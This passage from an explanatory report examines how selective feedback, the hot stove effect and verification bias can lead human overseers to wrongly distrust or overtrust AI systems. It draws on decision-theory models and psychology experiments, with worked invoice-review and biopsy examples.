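An overseer who knows about the hot stove effect may still be misled by it. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic errors can remain even when people process the evidence perfectly and know exactly how it reached them. Most earlier explanations of this kind assumed "naive" people who don't realise that their own choices have skewed what they see.

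Of the thousand reviewers, the 250 who stopped all know that some good systems fail on the first invoice, and that a reviewer who stops never learns whether theirs was one of them. They already took this into account when they estimated a 20% chance that their system is good. If they all raised that estimate to make up for the hot stove effect, the 50 with good systems would be closer to the truth, but the other 200 would be further from it. The reviewers know their distrust could be the result of bad luck, but they would have to try the system on another invoice to find out whether it was.

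Le Mens and Denrell's result applies when the search for information is "interested", meaning that the learner cares about what happens during the search as well as what it reveals. A laboratory testing an AI system on old invoices is doing a disinterested search, because it loses nothing when the system fails and has no reason to stop after a bad start. The reviewer's search is interested because the payments are real.

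Their model also shows that rational people can come to favour options whose results are easier to see. A reviewer may hear how a colleague's invoices turned out whether or not they asked that colleague for help, but learn about the AI system only by using it. Some reviewers will then develop a lasting preference for the colleague, even though the system is as good and they have no bias against software.

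Real people probably do worse than these ideal learners. In *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information*, Coenen and Gureckis (2021) found that people with different learning goals drew different conclusions about the same process, a bias the researchers had expected in people who ignore sample size. In *Why so gloomy?*, people who had played a game of repeated choices underestimated how rewarding the options they had not chosen were. Neither result alone can distinguish a reasoning error from the effect of selective evidence, since an ideal learner would also underestimate some options.

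### When stopping is the best policy

The reviewers who stopped after one failure were following a fixed rule, and a better rule might have kept them going. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) studies a learner who experiments optimally. The learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that can turn out well or badly, with unknown chances of each. In the paper's example, a walker can cross grass where there may be a snake or take a long detour, and finds out whether there was a snake only by crossing. The learner is Bayesian, is not risk-averse, and maximises total future payoff, with later payoffs counting somewhat less.

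The risky option is worth taking if the bad outcome is rarer than a break-even probability,

p_c = (good payoff − safe payoff) / (good payoff − bad payoff).

If the reviewer counts 1 for a correct invoice and 0 for a wrong one, working by hand is worth 0.75, and the break-even failure rate is (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 0), or 25%. If a wrong verdict loses nine times as much as a right one gains, and working by hand counts as zero, the break-even rate is 10%.

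De Lara proves that the ideal learner switches at most once, from the risky option to the safe one. The switch can come only right after a bad outcome, because a good outcome always makes it worth continuing. If the true probability of a bad outcome is below p_c, the learner either keeps taking the risk forever and eventually learns that probability, or stops and overestimates it.

One proof of this uses the Gittins index of an uncertain option, which is the guaranteed payoff per round that the learner would value as much as having the option available. The index counts both the option's likely payoff and what the learner would find out by trying it. The best policy is to try the option while its index is above the safe payoff. Since information can only add value, the index is never lower than the payoff the learner currently expects. So when the index has fallen to the safe payoff, the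 expected payoff is at or below the safe payoff too. This means the learner puts the chance of a bad outcome at p_c or more, which is an overestimate if the true chance is below p_c.

Economists already had an "Incomplete Learning Theorem", which says that someone following the best policy may never discover the truth. De Lara adds that the error is toward distrust. As in the earlier examples, there is no matching case of permanent overtrust.

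The invoice reviewer may give up on the system after one failure even when following the best policy. Suppose the reviewer begins by considering every success rate equally likely and expects to handle about 100 invoices before changing jobs. The best policy is then to try the system on the first invoice and, if it fails, never use it again. After that failure, the reviewer estimates the system's failure rate at 67%, while the break-even rate is 25% and the true rate is 10%. One in ten reviewers will therefore abandon this system after the first invoice, without having made a mistake given what they knew.

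The chance of wrongly stopping shrinks towards zero as bad outcomes become rarer, so an ideal learner will almost never abandon a nearly perfect system. De Lara also points out that a good outcome never triggers the switch under quite general assumptions, but that the permanence of the switch and the overestimate depend on a world that stays the same and has no fixed end date.

People also probably could not follow the best policy in full. De Lara calculates that someone who makes one decision a day for a year would need a stored answer for each of 133,225 possible records. A much simpler rule is to take the risk whenever its estimated average payoff is higher than the safe one. De Lara shows that this rule is more cautious than the best policy because it leaves out the value of what a trial would teach. The reviewer in the previous section used this kind of rule, so people who reason the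 same way will abandon good systems at least as readily as the ideal learner.

De Lara suggests that many countries' decision to give up nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan may have been a switch of this kind. The comparison is loose because the theorem requires that those who stop see nothing more, whereas a country that closes its reactors can still see how its neighbours' reactors perform.

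### Who bears the cost

An overseer who follows the best policy and ends up with a false belief has no reason to regret the policy. Before the first invoice, the reviewer could not have chosen a better one. But the best policy for one overseer may be bad for a group that could use the results.

In the example, a reviewer who expected about 1,000 invoices instead of 100 should give the system at least one more chance after a first failure, because there would be more time to benefit if it turned out to be good. Suppose ten reviewers in one department each expect 100 invoices. Together they have 1,000, and any result would be useful to all of them. But a reviewer who considers only their own invoices should stop after a first failure, because they bear all of the expected loss from another trial and get a tenth of the benefit. If the system is right 90% of the time, each reviewer who stops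 makes 15 more errors per hundred invoices than necessary. The department would do better to absorb the losses from trials itself and share the results.

The overseers' opinions can also mislead other people who act on them. If a manager asked the thousand reviewers for a yes or no on whether their system was good, 55% would say it was probably poor, although half the systems are good. Asking for probabilities and averaging them would give the correct 50%. A yes or no doesn't show how little some reviewers have seen, so the manager should at least ask how many invoices each opinion is based on.

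The loss is small when the overseer's own work is nearly as good as the system's, or when nobody else faces a similar decision. It can be large when people follow one another. Denrell and Le Mens (2016), in *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization and Collective Illusions*, model people who are more likely to try popular options than unpopular ones. A strong majority tends to form in favour of one option. If most people have by chance come to dislike the other, the group is unlikely to change its mind, because hardly anyone tries it. In a department where this has happened, a reviewer who wonders whether the system is really so bad has even less reason to test it, since one good result would do little to persuade the others.

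## Can an overseer who sees every recommendation find out whether the AI is better?

The invoice reviewer learned nothing about the AI system while working by hand. A doctor whose software gives a verdict on every patient can learn more, because they can compare even the verdicts they ignored with what turns out to be true. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (online 2023, in print January 2026), de Véricourt and Gurkan, two management scientists at ESMT Berlin, prove that such an overseer may never find out whether the AI makes better decisions than they do, even after an unlimited number of cases.

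### The model

An overseer handles a long series of cases and decides in each whether to act. In the paper's example, acting means ordering a biopsy. The prevalence, p, is the share of patients who have the disease. For each patient, the machine either recommends a biopsy (an alarm) or doesn't. The overseer forms their own judgement, looks at the machine's recommendation and then decides.

Sensitivity is the chance of an alarm when the patient has the disease, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the patient does not. The machine is one of two types, either better or worse than the overseer. The overseer knows how accurate each type is but not which type this machine is. Their belief, b, is the probability they assign to the machine being the better type.

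The overseer uses the prevalence, the two judgements and b to calculate the probability that this patient has the disease. They order a biopsy if that probability is at least r, the level of risk at which a biopsy is worthwhile. Because the stakes are high, they never order one just to test the AI.

When a biopsy reveals the truth, the overseer considers how likely each type of machine was to make that recommendation given the truth. If the better type was more likely to make it, b goes up. Without a biopsy, b does not change. The paper calls this verification bias, a medical term for the distortion that arises when people check the truth only in cases where someone acted.

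### Whose judgement counts

The figures in this example were calculated for this text using the paper's formulas. The better type of machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The worse type has 70% and 30%, and the overseer, working alone, has 80% and 20%. One patient in ten has the disease, and a biopsy is worthwhile once the risk of disease reaches 10%.

The overseer's belief about whether the machine is the better or worse type matters only when the two disagree. If only the overseer suspects disease, the patient's risk of having it is 5% with the better type and 16% with the worse. If only the machine raises an alarm, the risk is 20% with the better type and 6% with the worse. With these numbers, the overseer will follow the machine in both kinds of disagreement if they think it is more than 50% likely to be the better type, and will follow their own judgement in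 both if they think it is less likely than that.

For other values of r, there is a range of beliefs in which the overseer's decision depends on both judgements. If a biopsy becomes worthwhile at a risk of 8%, an overseer whose belief is between 29% and 68% orders one when either the overseer or the AI suspects disease. If it becomes worthwhile at 13%, an overseer whose belief is between 24% and 72% orders one only when both do.

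The model assumes that knowing the machine's type would settle every disagreement. In the example, this holds only if r, the risk at which the doctor orders a biopsy, is between about 6% and 16%. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is at least 5% would act on the machine's alarm whichever type it was.

### What happens in the long run

The paper's main theorems give four results, two for each type of machine. The percentages come from the example.

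| | At or below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine (threshold: 33% prevalence) | The overseer doubts it on and off forever. | The overseer recognises that it is better. |
| Worse machine (threshold: 65% prevalence) | The overseer rejects it. | The overseer either rejects it or wrongly accepts it for good. |

The thresholds are easiest to derive in log-odds, the natural logarithm of b/(1 − b). Log-odds are zero when belief is 50%, and each piece of evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. A hit, meaning an alarm for a patient who has the disease, multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, which adds 0.25 to the log-odds. A false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.3, which subtracts 1.10. One false alarm therefore lowers the log-odds about 4.4 times as much as one hit raises them.

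While the overseer follows the machine, hits and false alarms are the only results they see. The two balance when

p × α × ln(α_B/α_W) = (1 − p) × f × ln(f_W/f_B),

where α and f are the machine's actual sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and B and W mark the values for the better and worse types. The better machine's own rates give a threshold of 33%, and the worse machine's give 65%. The overseer's skill doesn't enter the formula, and neither does r.

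### Why trust in a better machine wears away

At 10% prevalence, an overseer who follows the better machine will on average see this for every 100 patients:

| Machine's recommendation | Truth | Patients | Biopsy | Total change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Disease | 9 | Yes | +2.26 |
| Alarm | No disease | 9 | Yes | −9.89 |
| No alarm | Disease | 1 | No | 0 |
| No alarm | No disease | 81 | No | 0 |

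The machine is right for 90 patients, but the overseer gets confirmation for only nine of them. The overseer's log-odds that the machine is better fall by 7.6 per 100 patients, or about 0.076 per case. An overseer who starts 90% sure that the machine is better will take 29 to 43 cases on average to fall below 50%.

Missing outcomes only partly explain the overseer's distrust. The worse machine gives an alarm for 34 patients in 100 and the better one for 18, so even before the biopsy, an alarm is slight evidence that the machine is the worse one, and no alarm is slight evidence that it is the better one. The modelled overseer counts alarms against the machine but does not count the patients without an alarm in its favour.

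The result reverses if the overseer also credits the machine for patients without an alarm. The better machine gives no alarm for 82 patients in 100 and the worse one for 66, so each patient without an alarm should add ln(82/66), or 0.22, to the log-odds. Over 100 patients this adds 17.8, or about 0.18 per case, which turns the average loss of 0.076 per case into a gain of about 0.10. The overseer only has to count how often the machine recommends doing nothing, which requires no extra biopsies.

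An overseer could also learn from the alarms alone, by tracking the share that turn out to be right. At this prevalence, half of the better machine's alarms are right, compared with 21% of the worse machine's and 31% of the overseer's own. An overseer who compared each biopsy result with the two machines' rates would gain about 0.04 in log-odds per case. The biopsies are therefore enough to identify the better machine, provided the overseer accounts for how the alarms determined who got one.

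In the paper's appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who applies the rules of probability to every case, including those without a biopsy, always ends up with the right belief. Even if the overseer gives the unverified cases too little weight, the doubt in the example does not last if those cases get more than about 43% of their proper weight.

The overseer reasons correctly about what each patient needs, given their belief, but ignores some of the evidence about the machine, which a Bayesian learner would not do. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a study of how to design recommendations for people who follow only some of them, calls the model's decision maker "(rational)", a description that needs this qualification.

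### The same bias in medical research

Medical researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a cut-off, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer.

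According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, researchers who leave out the unverified patients will overestimate a test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The table above is an extreme case because only patients with an alarm had a biopsy. Among them, the machine's sensitivity and false-alarm rate both appear to be 100%, while the true figures are 90% and 10%.

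The overseer therefore overestimates how well the machine finds disease and greatly underestimates how well it rules disease out. Which error dominates depends on prevalence. When disease is rare, most patients are healthy, so false alarms outweigh hits and a good machine looks poor. A poor machine can look good when disease is common, because hits then outweigh false alarms.

Statisticians have ways to correct for verification bias, and a widely used method by Begg and Greenes needs only simple computations. But as the simulation study's title states, such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives (patients whose disease the test missed). An overseer who always follows the machine has no false negatives on record.

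The bias can also affect what overseers believe before they start. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most common source of bias in the studies it covered, because laboratory confirmation was generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on surgical patients are likely to look better than they would in practice. A doctor who relied on the published results might start out trusting the AI too much.

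### Why the doubt does not become permanent avoidance

Once belief falls below 50%, the overseer in the example goes back to their own judgement. They order biopsies for 26 patients in 100, of whom 8 have the disease and 18 do not. The machine's recommendations are right for an average of 23 of these 26 patients. When the machine advised against a biopsy that then finds nothing, the overseer now sees that it was right. The overseer's log-odds rise by about 3.0 per 100 patients, or 0.030 per case.

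These 26 patients are a fair test because only the overseer's judgement selected them. This relies on the model's assumption that, among patients with the same true condition, the machine's errors are independent of the overseer's. If the same scans tend to mislead both, the comparison is less fair.

Suppose an overseer is 60% sure that the machine is better and then sees a false alarm. Their belief falls to 33%, and they stop following the machine. On average, it takes another 23 to 31 patients for their belief to rise back above 50%. They then start following the machine again, and their trust begins to decline again. In the long run, the overseer follows the machine in about 28% of cases, because at that share the trust they lose while following it balances the trust they regain while not following it (0.28 × 0.076 ≈ 0.72 × 0.030).

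Wavering still leads to worse results than relying on the machine. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, the machine alone would find 90 cases and cause 90 unnecessary biopsies. The overseer alone would find 80 and cause 180. The wavering overseer finds about 83 and causes about 154, which is a little over a quarter of the benefit of using the machine. An overseer who permanently stopped using the machine would get none of that benefit.

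This mechanism is also the reverse of the hot stove effect. The invoice reviewer could correct a false belief only by using the system, whereas an overseer in this model gets misleading evidence when following the machine and fair evidence when following their own judgement. An overseer who always followed their own judgement, and compared it with the machine's after every biopsy, would identify the machine's type at any prevalence. If prevalence was below 33%, an overseer who had to follow the better machine every time would become certain that it was the worse one.

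The proofs imply that consistent overriding does not reinforce biased learning, at least for an overseer who sees the machine's recommendation every time and continues to act in some cases. ESMT Berlin's announcement of the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), suggests that it can. The announcement's claim that frequent overriding need not come from an inherent mistrust of machines is better supported, because the overseer in the basic model has no such mistrust and still overrides a better machine in most disagreements.

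### How a worse machine can win acceptance

Now suppose that 80% of patients have the disease and that the action is exploratory surgery, which is worthwhile only if the risk of disease is at least 80%. The overseer follows a machine of the worse type. For every 100 patients, they see 56 hits, which add 14.1 to the log-odds, and 6 false alarms, which subtract 6.6, so their trust grows by about 0.075 per case. The machine also misses 24 patients with the disease, while the overseer alone would have missed 16, but the overseer never learns of the machine's misses because those patients don't have surgery.

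Not every overseer ends up trusting this machine. A few early false alarms can lead an overseer to take back control, and the fairer evidence they then see leads them towards rejecting the machine. As a rough estimate from the ballot argument in the invoice example, at least 46% of overseers who start out just over 50% sure that the machine is better will never stop following it.

Misses can stay hidden at lower prevalence too. If the two types of machine had the same false-alarm rate and differed only in how many patients they missed, false alarms would not help the overseer tell which type the machine was. An overseer who trusted the machine would see only evidence in its favour, however rare the disease was.

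The model therefore supports the claim about mistaken distrust only under some conditions. Screening programmes test populations in which few people have the disease. If the better type of machine also gives fewer false alarms, lasting distrust is the more likely mistake in these programmes. In the example, the overseer correctly identifies both types of machine when prevalence is between 33% and 65%. Above 65%, the only lasting mistake the overseer can make is to trust the machine too much.

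### What mistrust adds

The paper also considers overseers who are biased against the machine, including some who give their own judgement more weight than it deserves when deciding about a patient. The long-run results don't change as long as these overseers would still follow a machine they knew to be better. Their bias changes how confident they must be that the machine is better before they follow it, but the evidence still moves their confidence in the same direction as before on either side of that threshold.

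Overcounting the machine's errors is more serious. For an overseer who has returned to their own judgement, every ten verified cases include about nine in which the better machine is right, which together add 2.26 to the log-odds, and about one in which it is wrong, which subtracts 1.10. If the overseer counts each error more than about 2.06 times, the errors outweigh the successes and the belief keeps falling instead of recovering. At any prevalence up to 50%, such an overseer will eventually reject the better machine for good. At 80% prevalence, an overseer who counts each error between about 2.1 and 8.2 times may reject it permanently or come to recognise it, depending on luck.

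Milder mistrust still makes a better machine harder to recognise. If the overseer counts each error as 1.5 errors, the prevalence needed for lasting recognition rises from 33% to 42%. But mistrust also protects against poor machines. At 80% prevalence, an overseer who counts each error as more than about 2.1 errors always ends up rejecting the worse machine.

### When the best policy combines both judgements

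So far, the right policy has been to follow whichever judgement was better. The paper also covers machines that are most useful when the overseer combines their judgement with their own. One type raises alarms readily, so it misses few cases but causes many false alarms, and the overseer should act only when both judgements indicate disease. The other type raises alarms sparingly, and the overseer should act when either judgement indicates disease.

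An overseer who believes that the machine gives alarms too readily will order a biopsy only when their own judgment and the machine both indicate disease. Every biopsy then follows a machine alarm. An alarm-prone machine produces more hits and more false alarms than a sparing one, so whatever the biopsy finds, the overseer becomes more convinced that the machine is alarm-prone. If the machine is actually sparing, the overseer never discovers the mistake. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the overseer of a sparing machine is certain to end up with this false belief when the prevalence of disease is below a certain threshold, and may do so above it. Patients then go without a biopsy when only the overseer or only the machine indicates disease, although either should have been enough. The opposite mistake never lasts, because an overseer whose machine really is alarm-prone always finds out.

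### Do people learn in this way?

The modelled overseer knows exactly how accurate each type of machine would be, which few real overseers do. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI advised people on whether someone in an image was more likely to be over or under 21. It concludes that people may not treat such advice from an opaque algorithm as a signal of known strength. Participants got no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether experience would have taught them how accurate the AI was.

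There is better evidence that people overlook what they don't see. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from between 50 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every number that agreed with their guess but often left out some that didn't. Participants knew this, so they could have worked out roughly what the missing numbers were, but many just averaged the numbers on the screen. Of the participants who followed a stable, identifiable rule, 87% either corrected for the missing numbers exactly right or didn't correct for them.

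If overseers differ in the same way, some would recognise a better machine at 10% prevalence while colleagues who saw the same results would be unsure. Enke also found that people neglected the unseen numbers more when the calculation was more complex, and that a simple reminder about those numbers cut the neglect by about half. An overseer has one advantage over Enke's participants, because the machine's advice not to do a biopsy appears on the screen and only the truth about the patient is missing.

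How people count the results they do see matters just as much, and the evidence on this fits the model less well. In *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), participants chose between a risky and a safe project in each of 100 rounds. Two computers also voted, the majority decided, and participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it went ahead. In one version, the computers tended to vote for good projects, so the risky projects that went ahead were better than average. Only a couple of participants understood this. Most judged the risky project by its observed success rate and chose it too often. They partly corrected for this by giving four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their own vote had been decisive.

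These participants ignored the missing outcomes, as the modelled overseer does, but they relied on a plain success rate. An overseer who did that at 10% prevalence would find that half of the better machine's alarms were right. This would persuade them to keep the machine if they compared it with the 31% for their own alarms, but might persuade them to drop it if they compared it with an advertised accuracy of 90%. Whether real overseers come to doubt the machine as the modelled one does could therefore depend on which comparison they make, and the experiment doesn't settle that.

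Other people may fill in the missing outcomes. *Constructivist Coding*, an experimental study of decisions with selective feedback, found that such feedback did not impair performance. Participants partly reconstructed their memories from general knowledge of the task. An overseer might likewise assume that every patient without a biopsy was healthy. For the better machine at 10% prevalence, this would be nearly right, and its accuracy would appear to be 91% instead of 90%. For the worse machine at 80% prevalence, the overseer would count all 24 missed patients as successes, and its accuracy would appear to be 94% instead of 70%.

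## Do people make this mistake about other people and about unfamiliar options?

To test whether selective feedback sustains mistaken distrust, an experimenter has to know how good each option is and vary only which outcomes each group sees. Psychologists have run such tests with strangers, imaginary beans and cartoon bees. None of them involved advice from a machine, so a dislike of machines can't explain the results.

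### Strangers in a trust game

In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) suspected that people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are because they never find out about the trustworthy ones they turned away. Participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided each time whether to trust the person with money. According to *The Trust Gap*, PsyBlog's summary of the study, each of the 120 participants could keep €7.50 or hand it over. If they handed it over, it grew to €30 and the other person decided whether to return half. Handing it over pays on average if more than half of people share.

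Participants expected only 52% of the people in the videos to be trustworthy, but 80% were. One group of participants then learned after every decision whether the person would have shared. Another group learned this only about the people they had trusted, and the rest received no feedback.

With full feedback, the average estimate rose to 71%. These participants handed over the money 70.1% of the time and became more trusting as they watched more videos. Participants with selective or no feedback stayed too pessimistic. Paying people for accurate estimates did not remove the pessimism either.

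*Trust as a personal resource*, a later chapter by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, says that the bias vanished under full feedback. That is a little too strong, because full feedback removed about two thirds of the original error, and 71% is still nine points below the true figure.

This is the cleanest comparison of selective with full feedback because both groups judged the same strangers for the same stakes, and the researchers knew what each stranger would have done. If participants had stayed pessimistic because betrayals hurt more than successes please, full feedback should not have helped much, since it shows betrayals too. An instinct for caution might explain why participants' estimates started at 52%, but not why they rose mainly in one group.

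The experiment does not show a bad outcome creating distrust, however. Participants arrived with a low opinion, and selective feedback failed to correct it.

They also learned puzzlingly little from selective feedback. A participant who trusted 28 of the 56 strangers, choosing no better than chance, would have seen about 22 of them share, a success rate of 79%. Anyone who simply went by that rate would have noticed that 52% was too low.

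One possible explanation is that participants credited their own judgment. If they believed they had picked out the honest people, they could assume that most of those they refused would have kept the money. A participant who thought only 7 of the 28 refused strangers would have shared would estimate the overall rate at (22 + 7)/56, or 52%, which is where the group started. An accounts reviewer who gave an AI system only the invoices that looked easy could reason the same way and conclude that its successes were little evidence of how it would do on the rest.

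### Follow-up work from Cologne

Fetchenhauer's group at the University of Cologne has found the same pessimism in many other settings. The group reports that roughly 75% of people in such games honour trust, and that others underestimate this by about 20% to 30%. Senior executives of an international bank underestimated trustworthiness by at least 15% in each of 51 seminars. These results show that the mistake is common, but they don't test its cause, because the seminars did not compare kinds of feedback.

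Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes another Cologne project, on games that the same players repeat. The team expected trust and trustworthiness to decline when players learned nothing about each other's behaviour, and to rise when they did. People may behave worse when nobody trusts them, which would make the distrust partly correct. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also cite a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years and found that cynical beliefs and disrespectful treatment each led to more of the other. Some lasting cynicism about people may therefore come from how others treat cynics. This part of the explanation doesn't apply to an invoice system, which does not get worse because the reviewer doubts it.

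Trust in strangers also differs from reliance on a tool because people in trust games often don't act on their low opinions of others, as the hot stove effect requires. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which participants put the chance that a partner would return their money at 45% and 59%, but wanted a 62% and a 75% chance of winning before they would risk the money in a lottery. By their own standards, only 30% of them should have trusted the partner, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other.

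Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm. They argue that people are reluctant to refuse trust because doing so questions the other person's character. In two further studies, with 121 and 97 students, they presented nearly the same payoffs once as a trust game and once as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Students trusted in 63% of cases in the first study and 56% in the second, but cooperated in the dilemma in only 31% and 36%. They were slightly more pessimistic about their partners in the dilemma, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Other people who read the instructions thought the trust game resembled doing someone a favour, while the dilemma resembled poker or roulette.

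Politeness of this kind should protect strangers from the hot stove effect, since it makes people keep trying them. Overseers don't need to be polite to software such as an invoice system, so they may act on a low opinion of it more readily than participants in these games act on a low opinion of people. The studies did not test this.

Overseers also deal with the same system many times, whereas Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants met each stranger once. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, found that people who played repeatedly with the same partner generally adjusted their trust to how often the partner reciprocated. They adjusted less if the researchers had first led them to think badly of the partner's morals. Either selective feedback or stubbornness would have that effect.

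Experience can reduce a prejudice even when feedback is selective. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants played repeated rounds of an investment game with White and Arab partners. In both groups, fair partners returned the investment 75% of the time and unfair ones 25%. Feedback was selective because the round ended if a participant declined to invest everything, but experience still reduced the ethnic bias in trust. A reviewer who keeps getting invoices and can use the system on them has similar opportunities to change their mind, provided they sometimes use it.

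### Beans that nobody has eaten before

People who play a trust game already have opinions about strangers. To study how opinions form from nothing, Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), invented a computer game in which players chose whether to eat beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating some kinds added 10 points, and eating others took away 10. Players learned nothing about a bean they didn't eat. Afterwards, they sorted the beans into good and bad.

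In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times. They then identified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. This could be because students paid more attention to losses and remembered them better, or because they mistook some good beans for bad ones and never tried them again.

The second experiment, with 208 students, separated these explanations by telling half of the students what each rejected bean would have done. The other half, who saw outcomes only for the beans they accepted, again learned the bad beans much better than the good ones. This difference disappeared among the students with full feedback. Both groups were equally free to study the bad outcomes, so greater attention to losses cannot explain the difference.

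The two groups were about equally good at telling good beans from bad ones overall. Selective feedback changed the kind of mistakes students made more than the number. An employer who looked only at the total number of wrong decisions could miss this kind of distrust.

Fazio and colleagues then changed how willing students were to try beans. In one experiment with 137 students, good beans earned some students 10 points and bad ones lost them 2. For others, good beans earned 2 points and bad ones lost 10. The first group tried 73% of beans and the second tried 63%. The gap between how well students learned about good and bad beans was smaller in the first group. Another experiment found the same pattern. Some students did puzzles about an animal reaching food and got instructions that stressed gains. They were more willing to try beans, and showed a smaller gap, than students who did puzzles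 about an animal escaping a predator and got instructions that stressed losses.

In the experiment closest to an office rumour, 75 students read a note supposedly written by an earlier player. The note said either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad, and it was sometimes false. Students who had read false praise tried the beans, lost points, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students who had read an accurate warning. Students who had read a false warning mostly stayed away through all 15 encounters and at the end still thought the beans were bad. A few tried them anyway, and the more often students tried them, the more accurate their final judgement was.

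A reviewer can therefore develop lasting distrust just from hearing about a colleague's bad experience. But people don't believe every warning. In an earlier version of the experiment with a more mildly worded note, the manipulation failed overall, and only the students who acted on the note, about half, showed the pattern.

Full feedback did not change one bias. When students judged new beans, both feedback groups called more than half of them bad, even though as many resembled good beans as resembled bad ones. Students seem to have given more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to a resemblance to something good. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Positive versus Negative Valence*, treat the strength of such biases as a basic difference between individuals. Auditing every invoice might therefore correct a reviewer's opinion of the system's work on invoices but still leave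 the reviewer too doubtful about letting it try contracts.

### Do people leave the missing outcomes blank?

The simplest version of the hot stove effect assumes that a person who avoids something adds nothing to their record of it. Elwin and colleagues' *Constructivist Coding* (2007) offers a partial alternative. Participants in that study filled in the gaps in their records and performed no worse.

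The bean experiments make the unimpaired performance in Elwin and colleagues' task less surprising, because they show that overall accuracy can hold steady while mistakes shift from wrongly accepting things to wrongly rejecting them. They don't show whether this happened there, but good average performance does not by itself rule out the hot stove effect.

People's guesses about outcomes they didn't see can weaken or strengthen their distrust. A reviewer who knows that most invoice systems are right nine times in ten might assume the same of this system on the fifty invoices done by hand, and their low opinion of it would soften. If the reviewer instead assumes the system would have done as badly as they expected, they will count all fifty invoices as confirming that opinion. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, point out that some experiments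 suggest people do record an avoided option as though it had turned out as expected. They would expect this to deepen mistaken distrust. The participants in the trust game may have done something similar with the strangers they refused.

### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis study learning traps, which are false beliefs that survive long experience. The trap in their experiment can form without bad luck. They recruited 101 people online to play beekeepers who visited hives. The bees varied in four features, including whether they had spots or stripes and whether they had two or six legs. A quarter of the varieties were dangerous, and these all shared a particular combination of two features. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and harvesting from dangerous ones cost 10 cents. One group had selective feedback and the other had full feedback.

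Suppose the dangerous bees are the ones with both spots and six legs. A beekeeper who gets stung may conclude that spots are the problem and avoid all spotted bees. This rule seems to work because it prevents every further sting, but the beekeeper never finds out that half of the spotted bees are harmless. A beekeeper who always followed the rule would lose a third of the possible earnings by harvesting from only 8 of the 16 varieties instead of the 12 harmless ones.

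After 64 visits, both groups took a test without feedback.

| | Selective feedback | Full feedback | Truth or ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Decisions that fitted a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% | 75% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives | 35.8% | 28.2% | 25% |
| People who named the right two features | 22.9% | 40.4% | 100% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not quite significant. The groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested almost everything and were stung often.

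Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a computer model that gradually learns which features to attend to. The model fell into the trap when it received outcomes only for the hives it tried, but not when it received the same number of outcomes for hives chosen at random. This suggests that the trap depends on how feedback is selected, not just on how much there is. An employer could prevent the trap without giving a reviewer more information by choosing at random which of the system's results to verify.

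Reviewers of AI systems could easily fall into this trap, because the systems often fail on particular combinations of circumstances. A system might misread invoices only when they are both handwritten and in a foreign currency. A reviewer who blames the handwriting will process all handwritten invoices manually, including those in domestic currency, which the system reads correctly. The system will do well on the invoices the reviewer still gives it, so the reviewer will have no reason to reconsider. This distrust is narrower than giving up on the system altogether, and harder for a manager to notice.

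In 2015, Rich and Gureckis hoped that some changes to the task could free people from the trap, such as making each variety of bee more distinctive so that people would judge it as an individual instead of by a feature it shared with others. But in *The limits of learning* (2018), they found that people reliably fell into the trap despite various interventions that should have helped. In later versions of the bee task, trapped learners usually failed to notice when the rule changed, even when the experimenters had prompted them to expect a change.

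### Executives and online ratings

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Looking in the rearview mirror*, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) studied how managers' professional experience affects their companies' financial policies. Denrell cites their work as field evidence that the hot stove effect can explain executives' willingness to take risks. An executive who avoids borrowing after going through a debt crisis will not find out how later loans would have worked out.

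A crisis could also make executives cautious by teaching them something true about debt, or by leaving a fear that no later evidence would remove. To separate these explanations from missing feedback, researchers would need executives who avoided borrowing but still learned in detail how it would have gone, and companies don't create that comparison. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experience shapes risk-taking than that missing feedback explains the effect.

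Online ratings offer far more data, but on the collective hot stove effect, in which a low average rating deters the buyers who could correct it. Suppose two products both deserve 4 stars, but their first five ratings happen to average 3 stars for the first product and 5 for the second. The first then gets only five more ratings and the second gets 95, with both sets averaging 4. The first product ends at 3.5 stars, still well below what it deserves, while the second ends at 4.05, with its early error almost gone.

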